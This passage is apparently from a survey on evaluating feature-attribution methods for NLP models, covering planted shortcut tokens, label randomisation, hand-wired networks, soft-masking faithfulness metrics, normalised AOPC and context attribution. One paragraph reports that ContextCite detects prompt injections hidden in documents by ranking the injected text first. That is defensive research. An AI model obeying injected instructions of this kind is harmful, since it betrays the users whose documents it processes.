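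In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues made the answer more certain by inserting tokens that did not occur in the original data. Each shortcut follows one of three rules, where A and B stand for the inserted tokens.

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | A means label 0, and B means label 1 |
| Token in context | A and B determine the label only if a third invented token is also present |
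| Ordered pair | A before B means label 0, and B before A means label 1 |

The two-token rules imitate a known fault in film-review classifiers, which can learn to ignore most of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Neither "3" nor "10" alone would reveal the label, and their order matters.

To make the data, Bastings and colleagues pick an original text at random, insert the tokens at random positions, and label the text according to the rule. They add enough of these texts to make the dataset 20% larger. For the rules with two tokens, they also insert just one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label. This makes the model more likely to learn the whole rule and less likely to treat any text with an invented token as a special case.

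They then check that the model learned the shortcut, using a test set in which every text contains one. A model trained on the mixed data should classify nearly every text correctly, while a model trained only on the original data should do no better than chance. Across three datasets and three shortcuts, accuracy was at least 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for an LSTM, while models trained without the planted data scored 50%. Average accuracy on the original test texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so the models had also learned the real task.

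This verification also relies on changing the input, since it inserts words and observes the output, but it avoids two weaknesses of removal tests. The model has seen texts with these tokens in training, so such texts are not out-of-distribution, and the check only has to establish one large effect, not rank every word. Bastings and colleagues also ran a version in which the shortcut always contradicted the text's original label, which gave the model even more reason to rely on it, and got very similar results.

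But the verification does not show that the model uses both tokens of a pair. Every text in the test set contains the complete shortcut, so a model that used only whichever of A and B came first would classify every ordered pair correctly. The single tokens added to the training data discourage this, but neither check tests for it. If the model did ignore the second token, a method that correctly ranked only the first one highly would receive half the full score.

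### A simple gradient succeeds on BERT

The main measure is precision, the share of the k top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. The second is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens. If a method ranks the two tokens of a shortcut first and 13th, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 13. The table gives precision on the short sentences of SST-2.

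| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
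| Integrated gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm did best on BERT, although other researchers had dismissed it because it does not distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. Its lowest precision in the nine BERT experiments was 0.87, for the token-in-context shortcut in long film reviews. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline, both popular, mostly failed on BERT. Changing the baseline often helped integrated gradients, while raising the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

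Another published choice, averaging the gradient over the embedding's dimensions, also did badly. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study that used averaged scores found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

On the LSTM, the gradient norm usually found only one of two planted tokens. Gradient times input did better, as it had in the hybrid documents. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer also passes its input on unchanged, but they did not test this. All their results come from one trained model per setting.

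LIME's results again depended on the removal rule. For a token in context with BERT on SST-2, its precision was 0.88 when an "unknown" token replaced the removed words, 0.62 with a mask token, and 0.63 when the words were left out. BERT's fine-tuning inputs included the "unknown" token but not the mask token, which probably explains part of the difference. On the long reviews, LIME did about equally well with all three rules.

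### Relabelling so that nothing else works

A model may not need a planted cue, even if the cue predicts the label perfectly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) criticises an earlier image dataset in which the background indicated whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. The dataset's creators took the background to be the correct attribution, but Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier trained on these pictures was also accurate when it saw only the animal.

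Their remedy is to weaken every other route to the label before adding the cue. With two labels, they keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that ignores the cue can then expect an accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the original text carries no information about the new label, and p* is 50%. Any model that scores well above p* on a large test set must be using the cue. The test texts have only the kinds of alterations that the training texts also have, so this check does not depend on how the model handles unfamiliar input.

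They also count a highlight as correct anywhere a cue could appear. Suppose a watermark appears at the top of images with a positive label and at the bottom of those with a negative label. A model could identify a negative image by the lack of a watermark at the top, so highlighting the top would be correct.

For text, Zhou and colleagues used beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so only the articles revealed the label. A BiLSTM with attention, similar to the one Wiegreffe and Pinter used, classified more than 97% of reviews correctly. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs.

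In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and all the articles in the other half were the same randomly chosen word. When the informative half came first, its articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points between runs. When the informative half came second, its articles received 12.0%, about the same as the uninformative articles in the first half.

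This is strong evidence against reading the weights as scores for words. Attention may still have mattered to the prediction, since a BiLSTM's states mix information from several words.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one network selects words and a second makes a prediction from those words alone. When all the articles were informative, the rationales were nearly perfect, except in one model that was allowed to select very few words and tended to pick the first few in the review. When only half were informative, the models selected almost only articles, but some of these were uninformative, especially in models trained by reinforcement learning. The second network can ignore the uninformative articles, so a rationale may mislead a reader even though the prediction depends only on the words in it.

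They found a further weakness in image attributions, which often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar difference for text. It tests whether attributions identify the internal features of a network that change when someone edits a sentence. SHAP scored 0.792 for inserted words and 0.520 for removed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This difference matters when explaining a prediction that depends on a missing word, because a heat map has no place to show that word.

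### When two features carry the same information

Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection to ROAR as Madsen and colleagues did with "great" and "liked". If a model relies only on feature x₁, but x₂ predicts the label equally well, a model retrained without x₁ can use x₂ instead, and ROAR then marks the correct attribution as wrong. Relabelling the data avoids this problem because only the planted features predict the new label.

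Planted words can still be redundant. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), inserted code words force a model to choose the decision "immediate". When only one code word was inserted, removing it lowered the probability of that decision from about 0.98 to below 0.01, and all four attribution methods ranked the code word first every time. The table shows the results when any one of several code words was enough to force the decision.

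| Code words in the text | Leave-one-out, precision | LIME, precision |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Two, either sufficient | 0.714 | 0.893 |
| Three, any sufficient | 0.643 | 0.571 |

With two code words, removing either one left the probability at 0.97 or higher, as with "great" and "superb" in the earlier example. Leave-one-out is correct that neither removal would change the decision, but it scores lower on the test because both words count as right answers. Planting the words therefore does not determine how to divide credit between redundant causes.

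### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that even perfect accuracy does not show that a trained model uses all the planted features and nothing else. They trained a network on images with relevant objects at the centre and the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. Scoring attribution methods against all the planted objects would therefore have penalised a method that correctly ignored the centre.

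Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. Their main network recognises certain colours, counts the pixels of each and reports the most common one, so they know which pixels count for and against each answer. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. They also built a version that reacts unpredictably to colours outside its intended range, to imitate how trained networks may respond to unfamiliar input.

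This let them check removal tests against a known answer. They ranked attribution methods by how well each one matched the relevant pixels and by three removal tests, then calculated the rank correlations. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image in order of importance, deletion removes pixels from the full image in the same order, and Sensitivity-N compares the scores of groups of pixels with the effect of removing each group.

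| Removal test | Network reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours | Network ignores unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Unfamiliar inputs made all three tests less accurate, which supports the usual objection to these tests. But agreement was far from perfect even without this effect, so unfamiliar inputs were not the only problem. The size of the effect depends on how Zhang and colleagues wired the network, and it may differ in trained networks.

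The known answer still depends on the choice of removal rule. Zhang and colleagues designed the network so that adding any relevant pixel to the background, or removing it, changes the output by the same amount. Integrated gradients passed their test when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when it was black. The researchers acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones, so they use the test only to find methods that fail, and do not treat a pass as proof of faithfulness. They tested neither text nor transformers.

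### Passages that contradict what the model knows

When a language model answers a question, its answer can reveal which part of the prompt it used. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) first ask a model where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. If it answers "Newport", they add a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara and ask again. The answer "Ankara" must come from the passage, and "Newport" from memory. When they add a second passage that says "Calgary", the answer shows which passage the model followed. The experiment also appears in Sun's doctoral thesis (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

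Sun and colleagues tested five models with up to seven billion parameters on four datasets. They compared leave-one-out (with a padding token as the replacement), integrated gradients, the attention weights of one head in the last layer, and their own method, MechLight. MechLight finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, and shows where that head attends.

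MechLight was best overall at indicating the source of an answer. When two passages conflicted, its five highest scores removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used, compared with 17.9% for leave-one-out. Integrated gradients and attention revealed little. But MechLight has an advantage because it receives both candidate answers, and a user with an ordinary question would not know the rival answer.

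In long prompts, every method was also biased toward one position. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients were biased toward the second passage, and the two attention-based methods toward the first. Sun and colleagues found the same biases after swapping the passages, but could not tell how much came from the models and how much from the methods.

They conclude that integrated gradients have no value for making the use of context transparent, which is too strong. With one conflicting passage, integrated gradients ranked the answer word itself higher than leave-one-out did, and almost as high as MechLight did. The median of one divided by the word's rank was 0.310 for integrated gradients, 0.345 for MechLight and 0.175 for leave-one-out. They also used only ten integration steps, when 20 to 300 is usual.

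Sun and colleagues also measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency on two of the models, using log-probabilities. The table shows the results for one conflicting passage from Fakepedia, a dataset of invented encyclopaedia entries.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, Qwen2.5-7B (higher is better) | Sufficiency, Qwen2.5-7B (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness, Pythia-6.9B | Sufficiency, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
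| Leave-one-out | 843.7 | 1,047.2 | 815.6 | 1,100.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 834.6 | 1,053.0 | 811.1 | 1,111.5 |
| Attention | 849.1 | 1,028.2 | 614.1 | 1,115.6 |
| MechLight | 819.0 | 1,019.6 | 691.1 | 1,108.9 |

Comprehensiveness scores mostly disagree with the known answers. MechLight ranked third or last of four methods on comprehensiveness in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two datasets and prompts with one or two passages. Sufficiency scores agree better, with MechLight first in four of the eight, though some of its leads were tiny. Sun and colleagues call it surprising that integrated gradients and attention score well on removal tests but reveal so little about the source, yet elsewhere they say the removal scores support their findings. Leave-one-out's results are consistent with that claim, since it did fairly well on both kinds of test, but MechLight's low comprehensiveness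 is not.

The tests may measure different things. A passage can supply the answer while words in the question determine which fact the model selects, and removing either would lower the answer's probability. In many of the failures Sun and colleagues examined, the highlighted words were question words such as "who" or "what". These words give little indication of where the answer came from, but the model may well have relied on them.

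### From a blatant cue to ordinary text

An invented token that always determines the label is much easier to find than the weak, overlapping evidence in an ordinary review. Results also do not carry over reliably from one planted cue to another. With the LSTM on long film reviews, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the token mattered only in context. Bastings and colleagues accept that other shortcuts and models may give different results. They present their protocol as a way for developers to test methods on the kind of shortcut that the developers suspect, and argue that simple word cues are a common and important fault in real classifiers.

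Zhou and colleagues similarly compare their tests to the unit tests that programmers run on small pieces of software. They recommend that developers train a model that is certain to use a known feature, and check that their attribution method finds that feature, before they rely on the method for the real model. Sarpong and Commey endorse planted shortcuts because, unlike human highlights, they provide evidence of what a model relies on.

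These replies justify using planted cues to reject a method for a particular kind of model and cue. They give less support for using the best-scoring method to explain ordinary text. For instance, the gradient norm succeeded on BERT with tokens that BERT had not been trained on before fine-tuning, and this success may not extend to familiar words. Conflicting passages are closer to normal use and require no retraining, but they provide a known answer only when the passage contradicts the model's memory. If both give "Newport", the output doesn't show which source the model used.

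## Partial masking and the problem of comparing removal scores

Planted cues provide a known answer only where an experimenter can insert them, so researchers still use removal tests on ordinary text. Some have tried to make the scores fairer by masking only part of each word or by adjusting the scores before comparing them.

### What whole-word removal leaves out

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use attribution scores only to decide which words to remove. Suppose one method gives "like" a score of 0.8 and "movie" 0.1, and another reverses those scores. If these are the top two words for both methods, removing both gives the same result. AOPC removes words in stages, so it reflects the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. Three words scored 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 get the same AOPC as they would if scored 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

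Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, remove part of every word instead. They multiply each word's embedding xᵢ, entry by entry, by a random list eᵢ of ones and zeros:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability q

For soft comprehensiveness, q is 1 − aᵢ, where aᵢ is the word's attribution score, between 0 and 1. For soft sufficiency, q is aᵢ. If "dull" scores 0.9 and its embedding has 500 numbers, soft comprehensiveness sets about 450 of them to zero and soft sufficiency about 50.

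Let D₀ be the fall in the model's probability when every embedding is zero. Then

soft comprehensiveness = max(0, m(x) − m(x′)) / D₀

soft sufficiency = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(x′)) / D₀

with x′ masked as each test requires. Higher is better for both, unlike sufficiency in ERASER.

To compare the soft measures with the originals, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each measure scored a real attribution above a random one for the same text. Across five attribution methods and four datasets, the share rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. The soft versions did worse in only two of the eight comparisons by dataset. But chance would give 0.5, so even the better soft measure barely distinguishes real attributions from random ones. Ties count as failures, which may lower the figures somewhat.

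### Generated text

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the soft measures to models that generate text. Such a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and they found that the probability of the original token often fell almost to zero whichever words they masked. They therefore compare the whole distribution over the vocabulary before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance:

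H(P, P′) = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√pⱼ − √p′ⱼ)² )

The sum runs over all tokens j. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. If masking changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.64 and 0.36 to 0.36 and 0.64, the distance is 0.2. Soft comprehensiveness becomes the distance caused by masking divided by the distance caused by a blank prompt, and soft sufficiency becomes 1 minus that ratio, with a minimum of 0.

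The Hellinger distance does not measure whether the generated token became more or less likely. In the example, it is 0.2 whether the model had generated the first token, which became less likely, or the second, which became more likely. The original formula would record no fall in the second case.

ReAGent itself is an attribution method that needs only the model's output probabilities. It starts from random scores and repeats these steps:

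1. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
2. Measure how far the probability of the original output token falls.
3. If it falls, raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others.
4. Stop when the model still ranks the original output token among its top three after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.

On six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons by dataset or model. Zhao and Shan also tried replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. Random replacement produced less natural text and took thousands of updates instead of a few hundred, but soft comprehensiveness was higher on all six models.

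Other researchers have since adopted the soft measures. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to one token's embedding at a time and scores the token by how far the output probability falls. It keeps the noise low enough that the prediction stays the same whichever token is changed. Noiser had the highest faithfulness score in all 18 combinations of six models and three datasets.

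That score is the sum of the two soft measures, each taken as the logarithm of its ratio to the result for random scores, so a high value on one can hide a poor value on the other. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 on one dataset, Noiser's soft sufficiency was −0.96, worse than random, but its soft comprehensiveness of 4.14 brought the total to 3.18. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also gave a second language model only the half of the words that a method ranked highest and asked it to guess the output. It succeeded 51% of the time with leave-one-out's words and 45% with Noiser's. They present this as a test of plausibility, so it does not contradict the faithfulness results.

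### Higher scores keep more words

*Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identified a bias in the soft measures. These measures use attribution scores as probabilities of keeping or removing parts of the text, so a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test. Both improve its results. Average scores can differ for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Attention weights, for example, sum to 1, so they average 0.02 over a 50-word text unless they are rescaled.

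Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average equals a target π:

(1/n) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Raising scores between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 lowers them, and a power below 1 increases them. Every method then keeps the same expected share of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They also simplify the masking by keeping or zeroing each word's whole embedding.

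A classifier might rely only on the word "dull" in the sentence "the plot was dull". Method A gives that word a high score, while method B scores all four words equally.

| | Method A | Method B | Method B with α ≈ 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| plot | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| was | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| dull | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Expected words kept | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

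The output stays the same if "dull" is kept and falls to its blank-text value if "dull" is masked, so expected soft sufficiency equals the probability of keeping "dull". Before the correction, the uninformative method B scores higher than A, at 0.80 against 0.70. With a target of π = 0.25, A's scores don't change and B's sufficiency drops to 0.25, below A's 0.70.

The correction also discards some of the information that soft masking was meant to preserve. For example, the scores 0.04, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.64 are the squares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. For any target, the correction turns both lists into the same probabilities, so the test cannot show which list describes the model better.

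It is also unclear whether attribution scores should be treated as probabilities. Huang and Chan write that their measures reward calibrated probabilities of importance over accurate ordering. Integrated gradients, however, divide a change in output among the words, so a score of 0.3 means a contribution of 0.3 to the output, not a 30% chance of keeping the word. A poor soft score may therefore reflect the conversion to probabilities more than the attribution itself.

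### Which rankings changed

Huang and Chan tested their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, alongside seven other methods and random scores. They report uncorrected results only for Llama on IMDB film reviews. The table gives soft sufficiency, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | Expected words kept, uncorrected | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 (1) | 0.572 (1) |
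| Random | 80 | 0.132 (2) | 0.557 (2) |
| Layer gradient × activation | 19 | 0.091 (3) | 0.384 (joint 8) |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 (4) | 0.412 (5) |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 (joint 5) | 0.420 (4) |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 (joint 5) | 0.401 (6) |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 (7) | 0.384 (joint 8) |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 (8) | 0.526 (3) |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 (9) | 0.398 (7) |

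Attention rose from eighth to third, and layer gradient × activation fell from third to joint last. On soft comprehensiveness, random scores rose from joint sixth to second and attention from joint eighth to third. Equalising the number of words may not explain all of these changes, because the corrected figures also cover many masking levels instead of one.

Grad-ELLM had the best corrected average for soft sufficiency over five datasets on both Llama and Mistral. On Mistral, it scored best on three of the datasets, while layer gradient × activation scored best on IMDB and plain gradients scored best on SST-2.

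Random scores ranked first for soft comprehensiveness on all five datasets with Mistral. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads importance more evenly over its input, so random damage disrupts it more. But random scores contain no information about the model, so either all eight attribution methods give higher scores to words that matter less than average, or something other than faithfulness raises soft comprehensiveness.

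A later version of the paper, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, adds a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On soft sufficiency for this model, integrated gradients scored best on two datasets, plain gradients on two and attention on one, and attention had the best average. Random scores came last, as they should. On soft comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM had the best average, but random scores beat integrated gradients, gradient × input and DeepLIFT.

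The later version also includes a test in which the network reuses the attention weights it computed for the intact prompt, so masking cannot change them. On the smaller Llama, Grad-ELLM came seventh of nine on both measures, although it had come first in the January results. ReAGent came last on comprehensiveness, below random scores, but Huang and Chan had limited it to 32 updates to save computation. The two versions may differ in other ways, so fixed attention may not explain the whole change in ranking. Still, which method scores best seems to depend on how the network is allowed to respond to masking.

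### Is a partly masked embedding more natural?

Zhao and Aletras argue that whole-word removal produces out-of-distribution inputs and that soft masking reduces the problem. They describe their masks as a special case of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. A model trained with dropout has already been run with some values missing. But dropout usually removes a small share of values everywhere, while a soft mask may remove nearly all of one embedding and almost none of the next.

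A partly masked embedding also matches no real word. Deleting "very" from "a very good film" leaves an ordinary phrase, whereas soft masking usually damages every word in the phrase. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues warn that even small changes to embeddings can push text out of distribution. Like Zhao and Shan, they used existing models without further training, so the models had not learned to handle such masks.

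The higher share of real attributions that beat random ones does not measure how unusual the inputs are, and it may also reflect the bias that Huang and Chan found. For one news article, integrated gradients and random scores had similar ordinary comprehensiveness (0.186 and 0.194) but very different soft comprehensiveness (0.997 and 0.003). A large difference in average scores could produce the gap in soft comprehensiveness.

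Huang and Chan's whole-word masks avoid partial embeddings but return to erasing words, now chosen by chance. Some of their results also suggest that the masked prompts are strange inputs for the model. On BoolQ with Llama, soft comprehensiveness was 2.462 for Grad-ELLM and 2.381 for random scores. A value of 1 means that masking changes the output as much as blanking the entire prompt, so either partly blanked prompts often changed the output more than fully blank ones, or a few prompts with very small denominators inflated the average. A more direct test would measure how unusual the network's internal values are, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did for masked words.

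### Why AOPC cannot compare models

Keeping the same number of words for every method helps to compare methods on one model. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that comparing models raises a separate problem, because the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking of words can reach depend on the model. The paper calculates AOPC by averaging the fall in the model's output over every step from removing one word to removing all of them. The result is comprehensiveness if the highest-scoring words are removed first, and sufficiency if the lowest-scoring words are.

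They illustrate this with four small models that have four inputs, all equal to 1. In the formulas, "or" gives 1 if either input is present, and "and" gives 1 only if both are.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

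For the first two models, the exact contribution of each input is known, and ordering the inputs by contribution gives the best possible ranking. But comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies more heavily on one input. The last two models differ even more. The worst ranking for the "and" model scores 0.65, higher than the best ranking for the "or" model.

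The same happens with trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the limits for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

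For texts of up to 12 words, they find the limits by checking every possible order. For longer texts, they use a beam search like Zhou and Shah's, once for each limit. Keeping the five best partial rankings was enough for most datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. With five, a 512-token text took about ten minutes on BERT.

One study tested eight attribution methods on 12 models and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings before and after normalisation agreed. Lower values mean that normalisation changed the ranking more.

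| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often reordered the models but mostly preserved the order of methods within a model. Edin and colleagues therefore consider it unnecessary when a study only ranks methods on one model. They name eleven studies that compared raw scores across models, including Hase and colleagues' work on Counterfactual Training. The best comprehensiveness their search found on BoolQ fell sharply after that training. An attribution method could therefore score lower on the retrained model because the highest possible score was lower, even if it described both models equally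 well.

Some differences between models remain after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best method, DecompX, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa fits the methods' assumptions less well, but they did not test this.

Even when two models' scores have the same limits, the values between those limits may not be comparable. The average normalised AOPC over all possible rankings of the inputs is 0.33 on the "or" model and 0.67 on the "and" model, so a comprehensiveness of 0.5 is better than chance on the first and worse than chance on the second. Reporting the random result alongside the two limits would make such scores easier to interpret.

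The upper limit also comes from removing words, since it is the score of the best ranking the search can find. A normalised comprehensiveness of 1 means that a method scored as well as that ranking under one removal rule, which in these experiments was usually a mask token. On Ju and colleagues' model with a hidden switch for altered texts, a method could therefore score 1 and reveal nothing about how the model labels intact text.

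## Leave-one-out as the declared target for passages and model components

Some researchers explicitly aim to predict the effect of removal, which answers much of the circularity objection. Measuring that effect takes too many runs of a large model. Much of this work is on context attribution, which scores the passages or sentences of a prompt by how much they contributed to a language model's response.

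Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *ContextCite*. They distinguish contributive attribution, which looks for the text that caused a model to write a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports it, as a citation should. Suppose a document reports that sales fell by 3%, but the model writes that they rose by 3%. Nothing in the document supports the statement, so a corroborative method finds no source. A contributive method should find the sentence that the model misread.

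### ContextCite

ContextCite is close to LIME, with sentences in place of words:

1. Split the context into sentences and choose a random subset, giving each sentence an even chance of staying.
2. Delete the other sentences and compute f(v), the probability that the model gives to its original response. Here v is a list with 1 for each sentence kept and 0 for each one deleted.
3. Repeat this at least 32 times.
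4. Fit a linear model to the results, and use its weights wᵢ as the scores:

log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ

The logarithm is there because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, while a linear model's output can fall outside that range. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero, which suits the task because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which explained most of the response. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

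Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response when the k highest-scoring sentences are missing:

top-k drop = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without the top k)

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well attribution scores predict the effects of new random deletions. The experimenter adds up the scores of the sentences that remain after each deletion, then calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities across all deletions. The LDS is 1 when the two rankings match exactly.

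Leave-one-out gets the best possible top-1 drop, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an "oracle" for that case. ContextCite has an advantage on the LDS because it learns from the same kind of random deletions that the LDS uses. The researchers tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries, where it matched or beat attention, gradients and text similarity with only 32 runs. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

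### Checking what a response rests on

Context attribution can help check a model's answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that ContextCite scored highest for one of its answers, and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model's replies distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than when they gave it the whole context.

The scores can also expose prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, although some test sets had only about 20 examples. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester's suicide, not to the injected text. The model also refused without the injection, so the attribution was probably right.

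These are the kind of practical benefits that Zhou and Shah wanted attribution methods to demonstrate, but deleting sentences has side effects. In the passage "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John, so the effect of the deletion includes a change in the third sentence's meaning. Attribution can also fail when one statement in a response follows from an earlier one. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may find no source in the context for the second statement, because the first already supplies the year.

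### AttriBoT

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, take exact leave-one-out as their target and score each passage by how much the log-probability of the response falls when that passage is removed. Scoring 100 passages takes 101 runs, which is a lot of computation for a model with 70 billion parameters. To reduce it, they combine four shortcuts, which they test on Llama models with questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from several documents.

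| Shortcut | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | Reuse the computation for all text before the deleted passage | About 1.6 times faster, with almost identical scores |
| Hierarchy | Delete whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only in the best paragraphs | Paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the sum of their sentences' scores |
| Proxy model | Let a smaller model from the same family score the large model's response | Correlation with the 70-billion-parameter model of 0.94 for 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for 1 billion |
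| Pruning | Let the small model choose candidates, then rescore them with the large one | The small model's top ten included 85% of the passages that stood out for the large one |

Together, the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, so attributing a response takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

Liu and colleagues grade the shortcuts by whether they find the passages with unusually high exact scores. This comparison is not circular, because the exact scores can be computed, though doing so takes a lot of computation, and an approximation can get them wrong. But the comparison doesn't test whether leave-one-out is the right measure of what a response rests on. It also leaves out any passage that leave-one-out scores near zero.

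Some of the shortcuts could depart from the target in a useful way. Suppose two paragraphs state the same fact, so that deleting either one leaves the response unchanged. If the hierarchical method keeps only one of them, deleting the sentence that states the fact from the shortened context changes the response, and the sentence gets a high score. This score is an error by AttriBoT's own standard, but it shows that the sentence can support the answer.

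Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared ContextCite and AttriBoT with TracLLM, which searches long contexts using scores similar to leave-one-out, and TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style values with a comparison of the model's hidden states. The table gives the results on TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Higher is better throughout.

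| Method | Top-1 drop, Llama 3 8B | LDS, Llama 3 8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen3 8B | LDS, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.23 | 0.97 | 61.66 | 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 38.94 | 0.88 | 99.75 | 0.94 |
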